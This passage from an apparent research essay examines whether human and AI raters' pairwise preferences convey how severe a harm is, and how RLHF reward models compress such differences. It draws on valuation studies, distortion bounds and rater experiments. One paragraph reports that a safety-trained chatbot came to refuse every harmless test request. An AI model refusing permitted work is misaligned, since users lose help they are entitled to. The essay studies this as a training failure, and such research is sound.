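| 100 | 90% | 2.2 | 99.89% | 6.8 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 2.2 | 99.989% | 9.1 | 2,197 |

With logarithmic raters, preventing the grave harm is worth 9.1 points, more than the three small fixes. But five small fixes are worth 11 points, so they again score higher. These raters notice every increase in harm, yet the reward model still scores preventing the grave harm only about four times as high as preventing the small one. By the constant-elasticity formula used for the bird study, a rise from 2.2 to 9.1 points over a thousandfold increase in harm gives an elasticity of about 0.2. That is ten times the shoppers' figure and would meet the lower of the minimums that critics of contingent valuation have suggested.

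For the gaps in the last column, raters would have to make about one mistake in 3.5 billion comparisons when the harm is 10 units, and far fewer above that. No plausible group of people is that reliable. Scores fitted to binary choices will therefore nearly always compress large differences, however conscientious the raters are. (How real raters respond to the size of a harm is a matter for evidence, and the raters in this example are invented.)

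Compression matters even when prompts do not compete. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the solution that RLHF aims for on each prompt:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. With $\lambda = 1$, a gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by 9. A model that started at even odds would still give the worse response 10 percent of the time, whether it contained a typing error or a fatal dose. Halving the penalty lowers the figure to 1.2 percent in both cases.

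### More labels do not settle it

A natural reply is that a richer model of raters could correct for what they miss. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows why this is hard. It describes the log-odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ as

$$\ell_{ij} = a_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

where $v$ is what the rater would think of each response after proper deliberation, $a_{ij}$ is how much attention the pair gets, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, a habit of picking one response whatever its merits. Log-odds of 2.2 could come from a difference in value of 2.2 and full attention ($a = 1$), or from a difference of 220 and one hundredth of that attention. Whatever values someone proposes, there are defaults that make them fit the observed choices exactly. If the defaults are all zero, attention can still do most of the same work, provided that the proposed values put the two responses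 in the right order.

Collecting more labels of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of $\ell_{ij}$ but does not separate value from attention. Neither does a larger reward model or, on its own, a prior over rewards. Separating them requires something else, such as a reason to think that raters attend equally to every pair. Equal attention is hard to believe when the responses in one pair differ by a typing error and those in another differ by a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

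Whitfill and Slocum offer direct evidence against the Bradley-Terry assumption, from a dataset in which labelers stated how much each improvement was worth to them. They argue that the assumption implies a logistic distribution of these values, and report that the actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the assumption concerns how judgments of a given pair would vary if raters made them repeatedly. It does not restrict how the differences are spread over thousands of different pairs, which depends on the pairs the researchers chose.

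Their other test is more relevant. They trained one model on the stated amounts and another on binary labels, then measured how well each predicted held-out amounts. The model trained on amounts had 56 percent lower squared error. This suggests that the binary labels did not contain all the information in the amounts. However, squared error also penalises scores for being on a different scale, and only the model trained on amounts had learned the scale of the payments.

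### One label for each pair

The arithmetic so far requires a known $p$. But most pairs get only one label, and the formula would give an infinite gap from that label alone, so the reward model has to pool information from similar pairs.

The result depends on which answers the reward model treats as alike. Suppose the data contain thousands of pairs in which one answer has a wrong dose, and 70 percent of raters catch the error. If the reward model learns to group these errors, it will score answers that contain them about 0.85 below correct ones. If 99 percent of raters reject spelling slips, the gap for spelling slips will be about 4.6. The model will then penalise a spelling slip more than five times as heavily as a wrong dose, though no rater considers it more serious.

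Pooling people has a similar effect. If half the raters are pharmacists who reject the wrong dose 99 percent of the time, and the other half guess, together they reject it 74.5 percent of the time, which gives a gap of 1.1. The average of the two groups' separate gaps is 2.3. The pooled gap is less than half that average because the logistic curve flattens as agreement approaches 100 percent.

When the training data contain no similar pairs, a reward model's scores can be close to meaningless. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested a reward model on requests that a chatbot should refuse. The model had been trained on comparisons that judged only helpfulness and included no requests for unsafe content. Each test request had one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (for example, with a judgmental tone) and one response with the forbidden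 content. The model's scores did not separate the ideal, slightly bad and very bad responses.

The failure of this old model shows that a reward model trained on ordinary helpfulness will not necessarily learn that some responses are much worse than others. It is not evidence that raters are blind to magnitude, since nobody had asked them about such cases. Mu and colleagues corrected the scores with a set of rules. They had a language model judge simple statements about each response, such as whether it contained an apology, and added a weighted sum of these judgments to the score. The combined reward put the three kinds of response in the right order.

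Even this repair did not measure harm, because the researchers fitted the weights to make a better response outscore a worse one by a fixed margin, and they put all forbidden content in one class, however dangerous it was. Language models trained with the rules avoided forbidden content in 94 percent of their responses in an automated test, compared with 87 percent for those trained on helpfulness alone.

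Adding human safety labels caused a different problem. In the team's first attempt, only a third of the data on harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set. The safety data made up 1 percent of the reward model's training data. So a score gap can depend as much on which comparisons the team collects as on what raters think of them.

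### When users want different things

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility a training method can lose when raters do register how much is at stake for them and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but different users value different things. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The parameter $\beta$, which is not the scaling factor in DPO, controls how closely choices follow utilities. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 about 0.7 percent of the time.

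The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

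even with unlimited users. At $\beta = 5$ this is $2.5 \times 1.0067/0.9933 \approx 2.53$, so in the worst case users get about 40 percent of the utility they could have had.

Their proof uses a population in which a minority cares strongly about one response. Suppose that just under 20 percent of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At $\beta = 5$, the first group picks A over any alternative 99.3 percent of the time, and everyone else picks it 37.8 percent of the time. Overall, A and every other response each win almost exactly half of their comparisons, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, while each alternative's is 0.08.

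The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from an even split, because they already choose A nearly every time and a stronger preference could hardly raise that rate. Because choices are partly random, their frequencies convey some information about the strength of preferences, but very little when preferences are strongest.

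Methods differ in how close they come to the floor. Without a limit on how far training can move the model, standard RLHF ends up choosing the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback looks instead for a mixture of responses that no permitted rival would beat more than half the time on average. Since the best model is one of those rivals, the mixture must win at least half its comparisons against it, and this limits how much worse it can be. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. At $\beta = 5$ the formulas give:

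| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on movement | Worst-case distortion, limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash method | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard RLHF | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no bound |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a response that the language model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but fits the ones that matter less well as a result, and training then selects among responses whose scores are unreliable. There is no bound for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

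A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes this look much less alarming for RLHF. They show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the starting model produces. When the two match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards keeps the loss growing as slowly as possible with $\beta$, up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". A developer that collects comparisons of its own model's current responses should be close to the matched case.

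*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the Nash method's guarantee covers the population as a whole but does not extend to subgroups. A method can therefore do well on average while badly serving the minority with the most at stake.

These bounds support the view that choice frequencies reveal magnitude. When choices are deterministic, the worst-case loss can grow with the number of possible responses, as in the election example of Zhao and colleagues. Random choices remove that growth. Gölz and colleagues consider 2.34 a reasonable worst case, based on users picking a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time.

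But the guarantee covers only the utilities that guide people's choices. In this framework, a user who can't see that a dose is wrong has no objection to it, so the calculation omits the harm. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time, so the bounds don't cover trade-offs between prompts, such as a medical question and a request for a poem. Gölz and colleagues apply their framework across prompts in one case, the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models on their own prompts. There the population of users can be treated as a population of tasks. A model that is much better on a fifth of tasks and slightly worse on the others could tie with its rivals even though its average value is 2.5 times theirs.

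### Which errors in the scores affect training

A compressed score gap matters only if it changes what the language model learns. Developers mostly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher. This measure ignores the size of the gaps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a language model slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model tends to produce.

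Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort mistakes in the scores by their effect on training. A wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the language model's current average, because training will move away from that response anyway. It also makes little difference for a response the model almost never gives. Some mistakes help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training gets stuck on it for a long time. Scoring the mediocre response at −1 instead of 0.8 lets training go straight to the best one.

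Shang and colleagues use this to define a measure called harm-aware ranking accuracy. It doesn't count a misranking of two responses as an error if the rejected one still scores below the language model's average. "Harm" here means harm to the progress of training, not consequences in the world. The team trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They think one likely reason is that rankings carry only coarse information about the true reward.

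They also found that finer rewards are not always better. When a model had to satisfy two constraints and already met one much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both.

Magnitude-blind choices could produce one of the harmful errors they describe. In this error, a bad response that the language model often gives scores below the best response but above the average. Training can then be slow to move the model away from the bad response, even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. Suppose a fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose scores only slightly below the safe one. Plain ranking accuracy counts that pair as a success. The harm-aware version does too, because it differs only in not penalizing some wrong rankings.

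## Whether raters of AI responses register the size of a harm or benefit

To test whether real raters, unlike the hypothetical ones in the previous section, register the size of a harm, researchers could show people two AI responses, change only how much harm one of them would do, and see whether the choices change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, at least among the preprints where most AI research first appears. The existing evidence is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from people rating prompts, stories or documents, and from AI models giving advice.

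*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) comes closest to testing whether raters register the size of a harm or benefit. People chose between an original response and a version rewritten by a program to remove harm. On a question about competence, they chose the rewritten version 66 percent of the time. The share was 98 percent for an example about moral values, 90 percent for one about self-defence and 9 percent for one about patriotism. People's choices depended on the example, but the researchers did not vary the size of the harm.

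*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also comes close to testing whether raters register the size of a harm. It reports an experiment in which 602 people were randomly assigned to read about a serious or a minor harm. They answered questions about responsibility, not about which response they preferred. The serious harm was falsified financial information and the minor one was a filing error that made extra work, so the harms differed in kind as well as size.

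### Ratings that rise with the intended harm

The best evidence that people respond to degrees of harm comes from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to a chatbot, ranging from harmless (level 0) to unmistakably harmful (level 1). In one series about guns, the lowest-level request is about how to buy a firearm legally, the middle one is about how "no questions asked" private sales work, and the highest is for a guide to smuggling. The researchers chose 150 requests from the whole collection, and 100 people rated every one from 0 to 100.

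The average ratings rose with the intended level. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean that people put the requests in exactly the intended order. Nearly two-thirds of the requests came from the three middle levels, where differences are hardest to see, so a wider spread of levels might have produced a higher correlation.

But the levels do not measure how many people a request could hurt. The instructions told the language model to raise the level by making the request more specific about a harmful use, hinting at forbidden content, or writing something more people would likely find morally wrong. Because of the last of these, part of the correlation is built in. People also rated all 150 requests on a scale with an example at each end, so the study is closer to an internal scope test than to an external one. It shows that people notice explicit bad intent, but not that they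 would rate a plan to defraud 10,000 pensioners as worse than a plan to defraud one.

Li and colleagues also found higher ratings for direct dangers, such as harm to children, than for psychological and social harm. *ManagerBench* (2025), a test of how AI models trade off safety against practical goals, similarly reports that when people compared the harmfulness of two options, their scores varied considerably with the category of harm and the setting.

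*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades factual errors in AI responses, which is closer to the judgments that matter for training. Its scale has nine levels from 0 to 4. At level 2, a typical reader would rely on the error, such as the wrong year for a major event. At level 3, the whole response rests on a wrong claim, such as the wrong law in answer to a legal question. In a pilot, a human rater reliably distinguished six of the nine levels. This suggests that a person with clear definitions can grade how wrong an answer is. How much harm the error does is a separate question, because citing the wrong law does far more damage in a court filing than in a pub quiz.

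### Small differences in harm and small differences in wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed the same 15,000 ratings to find out whether such answers express real preferences. They looked for pairs of similar requests and found seven. They judged that four pairs differed in how harmful they were, and that the other three differed only in wording. These are the mean ratings, with the higher one second:

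| Subject of the two requests | Difference between them | Lower mean | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning children's trust online | Aged 14 to 16, or under 12 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Cruelty to a cat | Less or more graphic | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| Objects used for self-injury | With or without a stated wish to avoid the risks | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| School records | Grades, or personal details in general | 28.4 | 51.1 |
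| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | Wording only | 64.7 | 79.6 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | Wording only | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Wording only | 6.2 | 6.2 |

In three of the four pairs that were meant to differ, the more serious request scored only five or six points higher. Changing the wording shifted the reactor ratings by 15 points, and about a quarter of the raters gave the two reactor requests scores more than 30 points apart.

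This is the closest these studies come to testing whether raters respond to size, and it suggests that they respond weakly. However, nobody knows how large the differences should have been. Someone who rates the manipulation of a 15-year-old at 80 has little room left on the scale for a younger child, and may think the two are almost equally bad. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The reactor pair is debatable because only one version mentions raising the reactivity "rapidly" while ignoring alarms, and one doubtful pair matters a lot when there are only seven.

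In their best-known result, they report that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. In the simulation behind this claim, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They then compared draws from all raters with draws from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half.

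An appendix gives lower counts. Across 150 requests, 17 verdicts (about 11 percent) changed when the draws came only from consistent raters, and 11 changed when they came only from inconsistent ones. Together these make 28, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure of nearly one in five may combine both comparisons. If so, removing inconsistent raters reversed about one verdict in nine.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency causes a bigger problem for judging whether raters register the size of a harm. They took each person's ratings of requests on one theme, such as privacy, and divided the variance by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. But requests on the same theme range from innocent to malicious. A person who rates the innocent ones at 10 and the malicious ones at 90 will have a high variance, while a person who rates everything about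 privacy at 70 will look perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the raters who respond most to degrees of harm. If some of the remaining raters were condemning whole topics, that could also help explain why the consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average.

Some of the inconsistency is plainly noise. In a second dataset, where people scored actual AI responses, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. That reply involved no harm or benefit, so the scores aren't evidence of how people treat a serious harm.

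### Asking people how many would suffer

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had people directly rate how severe a harm was and how many people it would affect. The raters read short stories about harms that AI might cause in about five years' time, such as political manipulation or unemployment. They scored each story from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, and what the team called magnitude, which ran from "a small number of people" to "the majority of people in society".

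Six or seven people rated each of 234 stories, and they hardly agreed. The average reliability score was 0.07, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even so, an AI model predicted average human ratings fairly well. On 18 stories rated by a larger group of 109 people, its scores correlated with the human averages at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude.

These results are compatible because averaging removes noise. If 0.07 is the correlation between two people's ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over $k$ people:

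$$R_k = \frac{k \times 0.07}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.07}$$

Reliability is 0.07 for one person's rating, 0.31 for the average of six people's ratings, and 0.73 for the average of 36, roughly the number who rated each story in the larger group. If the larger group agreed no better than the smaller ones did, even a perfect predictor should correlate with the 36-person average at no more than about 0.85, the square root of 0.73. The ratings therefore contained a signal about severity and numbers, but any one person's rating contained very little of it, which is a problem for preference datasets with a single label for each pair.

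The low agreement does not show that people ignore numbers. Each story was a different piece of fiction, so the researchers did not change only the number of people who suffered. Two raters could easily have imagined different numbers of victims. The study is mainly evidence about noise, although it shows that the noise affects judgments of size as well as taste.

### Length and confidence

Raters who choose the better response may be reacting to something that merely tends to accompany quality. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to assess AI-written documents for 30 realistic legal tasks. The team had one AI model write three versions of each document, instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in matters such as precision and depth of analysis. In 1,530 pairwise choices, the lawyers preferred the version from the higher level 66.9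 percent of the time. When they instead scored documents against a list of criteria, which took more than twice as long, their scores favoured the higher level only 54.2 percent of the time.

The excellent documents were usually longer than the weaker ones. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to be the longer ones and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They assumed that being longer helps an excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it. On that assumption, about 66 percent of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance came from their length. Because this is more than half, it also implies that the excellent documents won slightly fewer than half of their comparisons once they were shorter.

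Longer legal documents may be better because they can cover more exceptions. The team had also deliberately kept the differences in quality subtle. The experiment did not vary how much a bad document could harm a client, so it can't show whether lawyers respond to the size of a harm. It does show that even experts' choices can closely follow a visible feature, and such a feature could easily outweigh the difference between a harmless omission and a ruinous one.

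An older study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), suggests that people also miss errors when a response sounds confident. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, most of them from the language models of the time, for ten types of error. Another group scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

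Part of that gap may come from the method. Crowdworkers agreed less about whether a text contained a factual error than about whether it was a refusal, and noisy measurement makes a factor look less important than it is. They also recorded only whether a text contained an error, so a wrong date counted the same as a wrong dose. The low weight given to factual errors therefore does not show how people treat serious ones. Harmful responses made up less than 1 percent of the texts, which was too few to test.

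The second experiment by Hosking and colleagues is more informative about why raters might overlook harm. They had models answer either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Raters might therefore prefer a confident answer with a dangerous dose because they miss the error, however much weight they would give the harm if they noticed it.

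### AI models as judges

AI models now make many of the comparisons between AI responses, so their sensitivity to size matters as much as people's. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. When nine models rated the sums one at a time, their ratings grew in proportion to the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. This power works like a scope elasticity. At 0.37, a sixtyfold increase in the sum makes the rating about 4.5 times as strong, while at 0.01 it makes the rating only 4 percent stronger. However, ratings of feeling normally grow slowly with size, and the models were rating sums of money, not responses.

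Models seem to favor saving more people over fewer. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports preference scores in which outcomes that save many people tend to rank near the top and outcomes that save one person near the bottom. But one model scored saving 60 humans at 2.91 and saving two at 2.27, a small difference for thirty times as many lives. *ERRORQUAKE* reports that AI judges used the in-between levels of the nine-level scale for factual errors even less than the human rater did.

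In the most thorough test, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published valuation survey about water quality in the Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a cleanup that would raise its taxes for five years. The survey described water quality on a scale from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). There were nine cleanups, one for each combination of three improvements and three areas. Each model voted ten times on each cleanup at every combination of ten tax levels and three household incomes, for 16,200 votes across the six models.

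They took a model's price to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. The strictest scope test compared the prices for raising all water to at least Level 2 and to at least Level 3. The first cleanup includes everything in the second and more, so its price should be at least as high. The six models together violated this once, by an amount small enough to be chance.

That near-perfect record is weak evidence that the models respond to the size of the cleanup. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. A model that votes yes to nearly everything can't rank the larger cleanup below the smaller one, even if it ignores their sizes.

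A second test compared the household's local watershed with the whole study region, which contains that watershed and is about 25 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o priced the region lower than the watershed in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

Passing again required only that the price not fall. Alexander and Kling also estimated each model's price with a smooth curve, and give the averages from the original survey of people for comparison. At a household income of $75,000, the yearly amounts changed as follows between the local watershed and the whole region:

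| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People in the original survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level better everywhere | $1,155 to $1,463 | $1,623 to $2,066 | $316 to $300 |
| At least Level 2 everywhere | $1,808 to $1,753 | Over $3,000 for both | $492 to $463 |
| At least Level 3 everywhere | $1,220 to $1,058 | $1,184 to $1,747 | $217 to $207 |

The largest rise, from $1,184 to $1,747, is an elasticity of about 0.12. Sonnet 5's two falls are within sampling error, but its results are also consistent with giving the rest of the region no value. It did value a single distant watershed, at $485 for the Level 3 improvement when that was the only one on offer. People in the original survey also offered no more for the region than for their own watershed, although the comparison is rough because their watersheds varied in size.

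A household answering a survey may simply not care about distant rivers, but an adviser who recommends paying less for one cleanup than for another that it fully includes has made an error. The test is still about policy advice, though, with the area and improvement stated in a table, whereas a model comparing two chatbot answers usually has to work out for itself who might be harmed.

### The missing experiment

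A direct test could adapt the external scope test by asking people for a choice instead of a payment. Three separate groups would choose between two responses to the same request, one safe and the other more helpful but with a harmful error. The error would harm 1 person in the first group's version, 100 in the second's and 10,000 in the third's.

An experiment on this has to vary the number of victims and keep everything else the same. One way is to change only the request and keep the same two responses, one of which gives a wrong dose. A nurse might ask for dosing instructions for one patient, for a clinic with 100 patients, or for a leaflet that will go to 10,000. Raters would also need enough medical information to recognise the error, since the experiment tests whether they weigh a harm they have recognised.

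The starting point matters too. If everyone already picks the safe response when one person is at risk, the share cannot rise, and a flat result would reflect the limits of binary labels that Whitfill and Slocum describe, not magnitude blindness. The researchers should first adjust the helpfulness of the risky response until, say, 80 percent of people choose the safe one in the single-patient version. The main accounts then predict different patterns, which these invented figures illustrate:

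| How people judge the harm | 1 person | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| They picture one typical victim | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Their attitude grows slightly stronger | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Their concern levels off early | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Their odds of choosing safety rise in proportion to the harm | 80% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |

The first two rows follow from the view that people express attitudes, and the third follows from the defenders' argument about diminishing value. That argument is much less plausible here than it was for birds, because few people would say that saving more patients adds little value after the first hundred. In the last row, raters' choices would reflect size about as well as choices can.

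Defenders of contingent valuation would explain a flat result differently. People might doubt that a wrong dose would ever reach 10,000 patients because somebody would notice the error first, much as people in the Lofoten survey doubted the largest spill. The researchers should therefore ask everyone afterwards how many people they thought the error would harm and how likely that was. The answers would also distinguish people who missed the number from people who read it and gave it no weight.

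A small experiment would not settle much. To detect a rise from 80 to 85 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of success, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85 - 0.80)^2} \approx 900$$

people, or about 2,700 in all. The figure rises to about 1,200 per group if the researchers compare all three pairs of groups and correct for it. With only 100 people per group, they could expect to detect a rise only if it reached about 13 points, and a null result would be as ambiguous as the one in the bird study. They would also need many different requests, because one story about a nurse could produce a result that holds only for nurses.

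The same design would be easy to run on AI judges, since researchers can ask a model the same question 900 times. But the answers would show only how that model responds, not how 900 independent judges would.

Even a statistically significant rise might make little difference to training. If raters choose the safe response 80 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 1.39 points above the risky one, and the gap grows to 1.73 points if they choose it 85 percent of the time. A reward model that learned these gaps would favour the safe response by only a quarter more when a hundred times as many patients were at risk.

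## Whether judging two responses side by side restores sensitivity to size

Each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number, but someone comparing two chatbot responses sees both. Raters of AI responses could therefore be more sensitive to size than the shoppers were. Psychologists call judging options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging each option alone "separate evaluation". People can rank the same options in opposite orders depending on which they do.

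### Broken saucers and unfamiliar exams

In a classic experiment, Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware at a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 31 intact pieces and was clearly worth more. The students offered these mean amounts:

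| How students saw the sets | 24 intact pieces | 31 intact and 9 broken pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One set alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

His explanation is the evaluability hypothesis, which he had tested on second-hand dictionaries and job candidates in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996). Few students know whether 31 pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken saucers are bad. Students who see only one set therefore rely on what is easy to judge, while those who see both can compare the number of good pieces.

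Students who saw both sets offered more for the one with more intact pieces, but not proportionally more. They offered 8 percent more for 29 percent more intact pieces, an elasticity of about 0.3. In another of Hsee's experiments, students who saw two servings of ice cream side by side offered 19 percent more for 14 percent more ice cream.

*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) describes itself as a mostly successful replication. A conference talk about it, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives more detail. The team repeated three experiments with 403 participants. In all three, people who saw only the lesser option again valued it more than people who saw only the better option valued that one. For the dinnerware, the difference was 0.76 standard deviations, compared with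 0.97 in the original. The team found weaker support for the claim that people favour the better option when they see both, which is the half of Hsee's result that matters for AI raters.

A reference point can help even when people see only one option. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam, and some also learned the average score or the range of scores:

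| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about the exam rated the best score only 0.7 points higher than the worst, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who knew the range rated it 5.3 points higher. They mostly distinguished scores above the average from scores below it.

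This suggests another reason the shoppers' answers barely changed with the number of birds. They probably had little idea whether 20,000 was a large number of birds to die in ponds. The percentages in the questionnaire gave them a reference point, but made all three numbers look small.

Seeing two responses side by side should help a rater in the same way when the responses differ in something that is hard to judge alone. But the evaluability hypothesis assumes that people know which direction is better, as they do with exam scores and intact plates. A rater who sees 5 milligrams in one response and 50 in the other will notice the difference but may not know which dose is dangerous. If both responses recommend 50 milligrams, comparing them won't draw the rater's attention to the dose.

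The number of people at risk often depends on the request rather than the response. If a nurse asks for dosing instructions for a leaflet that will go to 10,000 patients, either response would reach all 10,000. A rater who sees the responses side by side therefore has no smaller number to compare with 10,000.

### When one person prices several quantities

Valuation researchers similarly choose between external and internal scope tests. Lopes and Kipperberg include the difference between joint and isolated evaluation among their 13 explanations for scope insensitivity. They found that earlier oil spill studies typically used internal tests. They knew of only three that used an external test, including the one by Desvousges's team, and only one of the three passed.

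Sensitivity to scope also depends on what people know before they give their first answer. Lopes and Kipperberg cite a 2004 study by the economist Ian Bateman and his colleagues, which compared two ways of asking one person about several quantities. Researchers either describe all the quantities before asking the person to value any of them (advance disclosure) or reveal each quantity only when they ask about it (stepwise disclosure). Advance disclosure produced sensitivity to scope on both internal and external tests, while stepwise disclosure did not reliably do so. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, since people who know the full range can judge even the first quantity against it.

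The elasticity was much higher in Chung's study, where people saw both rainforest programmes first, than in the Lofoten survey, where each person saw one oil spill. But the two surveys differed in so many other ways that this comparison is only suggestive.

People can pass an internal test by picking the first amount almost arbitrarily and then keeping the second consistent with it. This is a serious problem for a court that needs a dollar figure, but less serious for a reward model, which requires only the relative sizes of the differences between responses. If raters gave consistent relative judgments about harms of very different sizes, those judgments could be useful even if their overall level were arbitrary.

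### Language models rating sums of money

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested how comparison affects AI models. Nine models rated how gains and losses of money would feel. When they rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponent linking ratings to amounts was at most 0.37. With an exponent of 1, a gain ten times as large would get a rating ten times as high.

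The researchers then tested two of the models in two other ways. In one, the model still rated one sum at a time but could see its earlier ratings. In the other, it rated all 40 gains and losses in a single list. The curves that the researchers fitted to the ratings of gains give these values, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Model | What the model could see | Exponent | Rating for £1 | Rating for £10 |
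|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One sum | 0.20 | 18.4 | 29.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | One sum and its earlier ratings | 0.56 | 11.0 | 39.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All sums in one list | 0.96 | 4.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | One sum | 0.16 | 26.7 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | One sum and its earlier ratings | 0.34 | 20.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | All sums in one list | 0.98 | 1.6 | 15.3 |

The exponents for the list were between 0.87 and 0.98 across gains and losses. When the researchers replaced the sums with percentage changes in a stock's price, the exponents again rose, from 0.26–0.43 for separate ratings to about 0.98 or 0.99 for the list.

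Part of the effect may come from the format, because a model that writes 40 ratings in a row might spread them out even if it is insensitive to the amounts. Letting the model see its earlier ratings is a better test of comparison, since it still gives one rating at a time. Showing the earlier ratings raised the exponents to between 0.34 and 0.56, but separate runs of the same model varied widely. In some runs the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts, and in others they barely changed with them.

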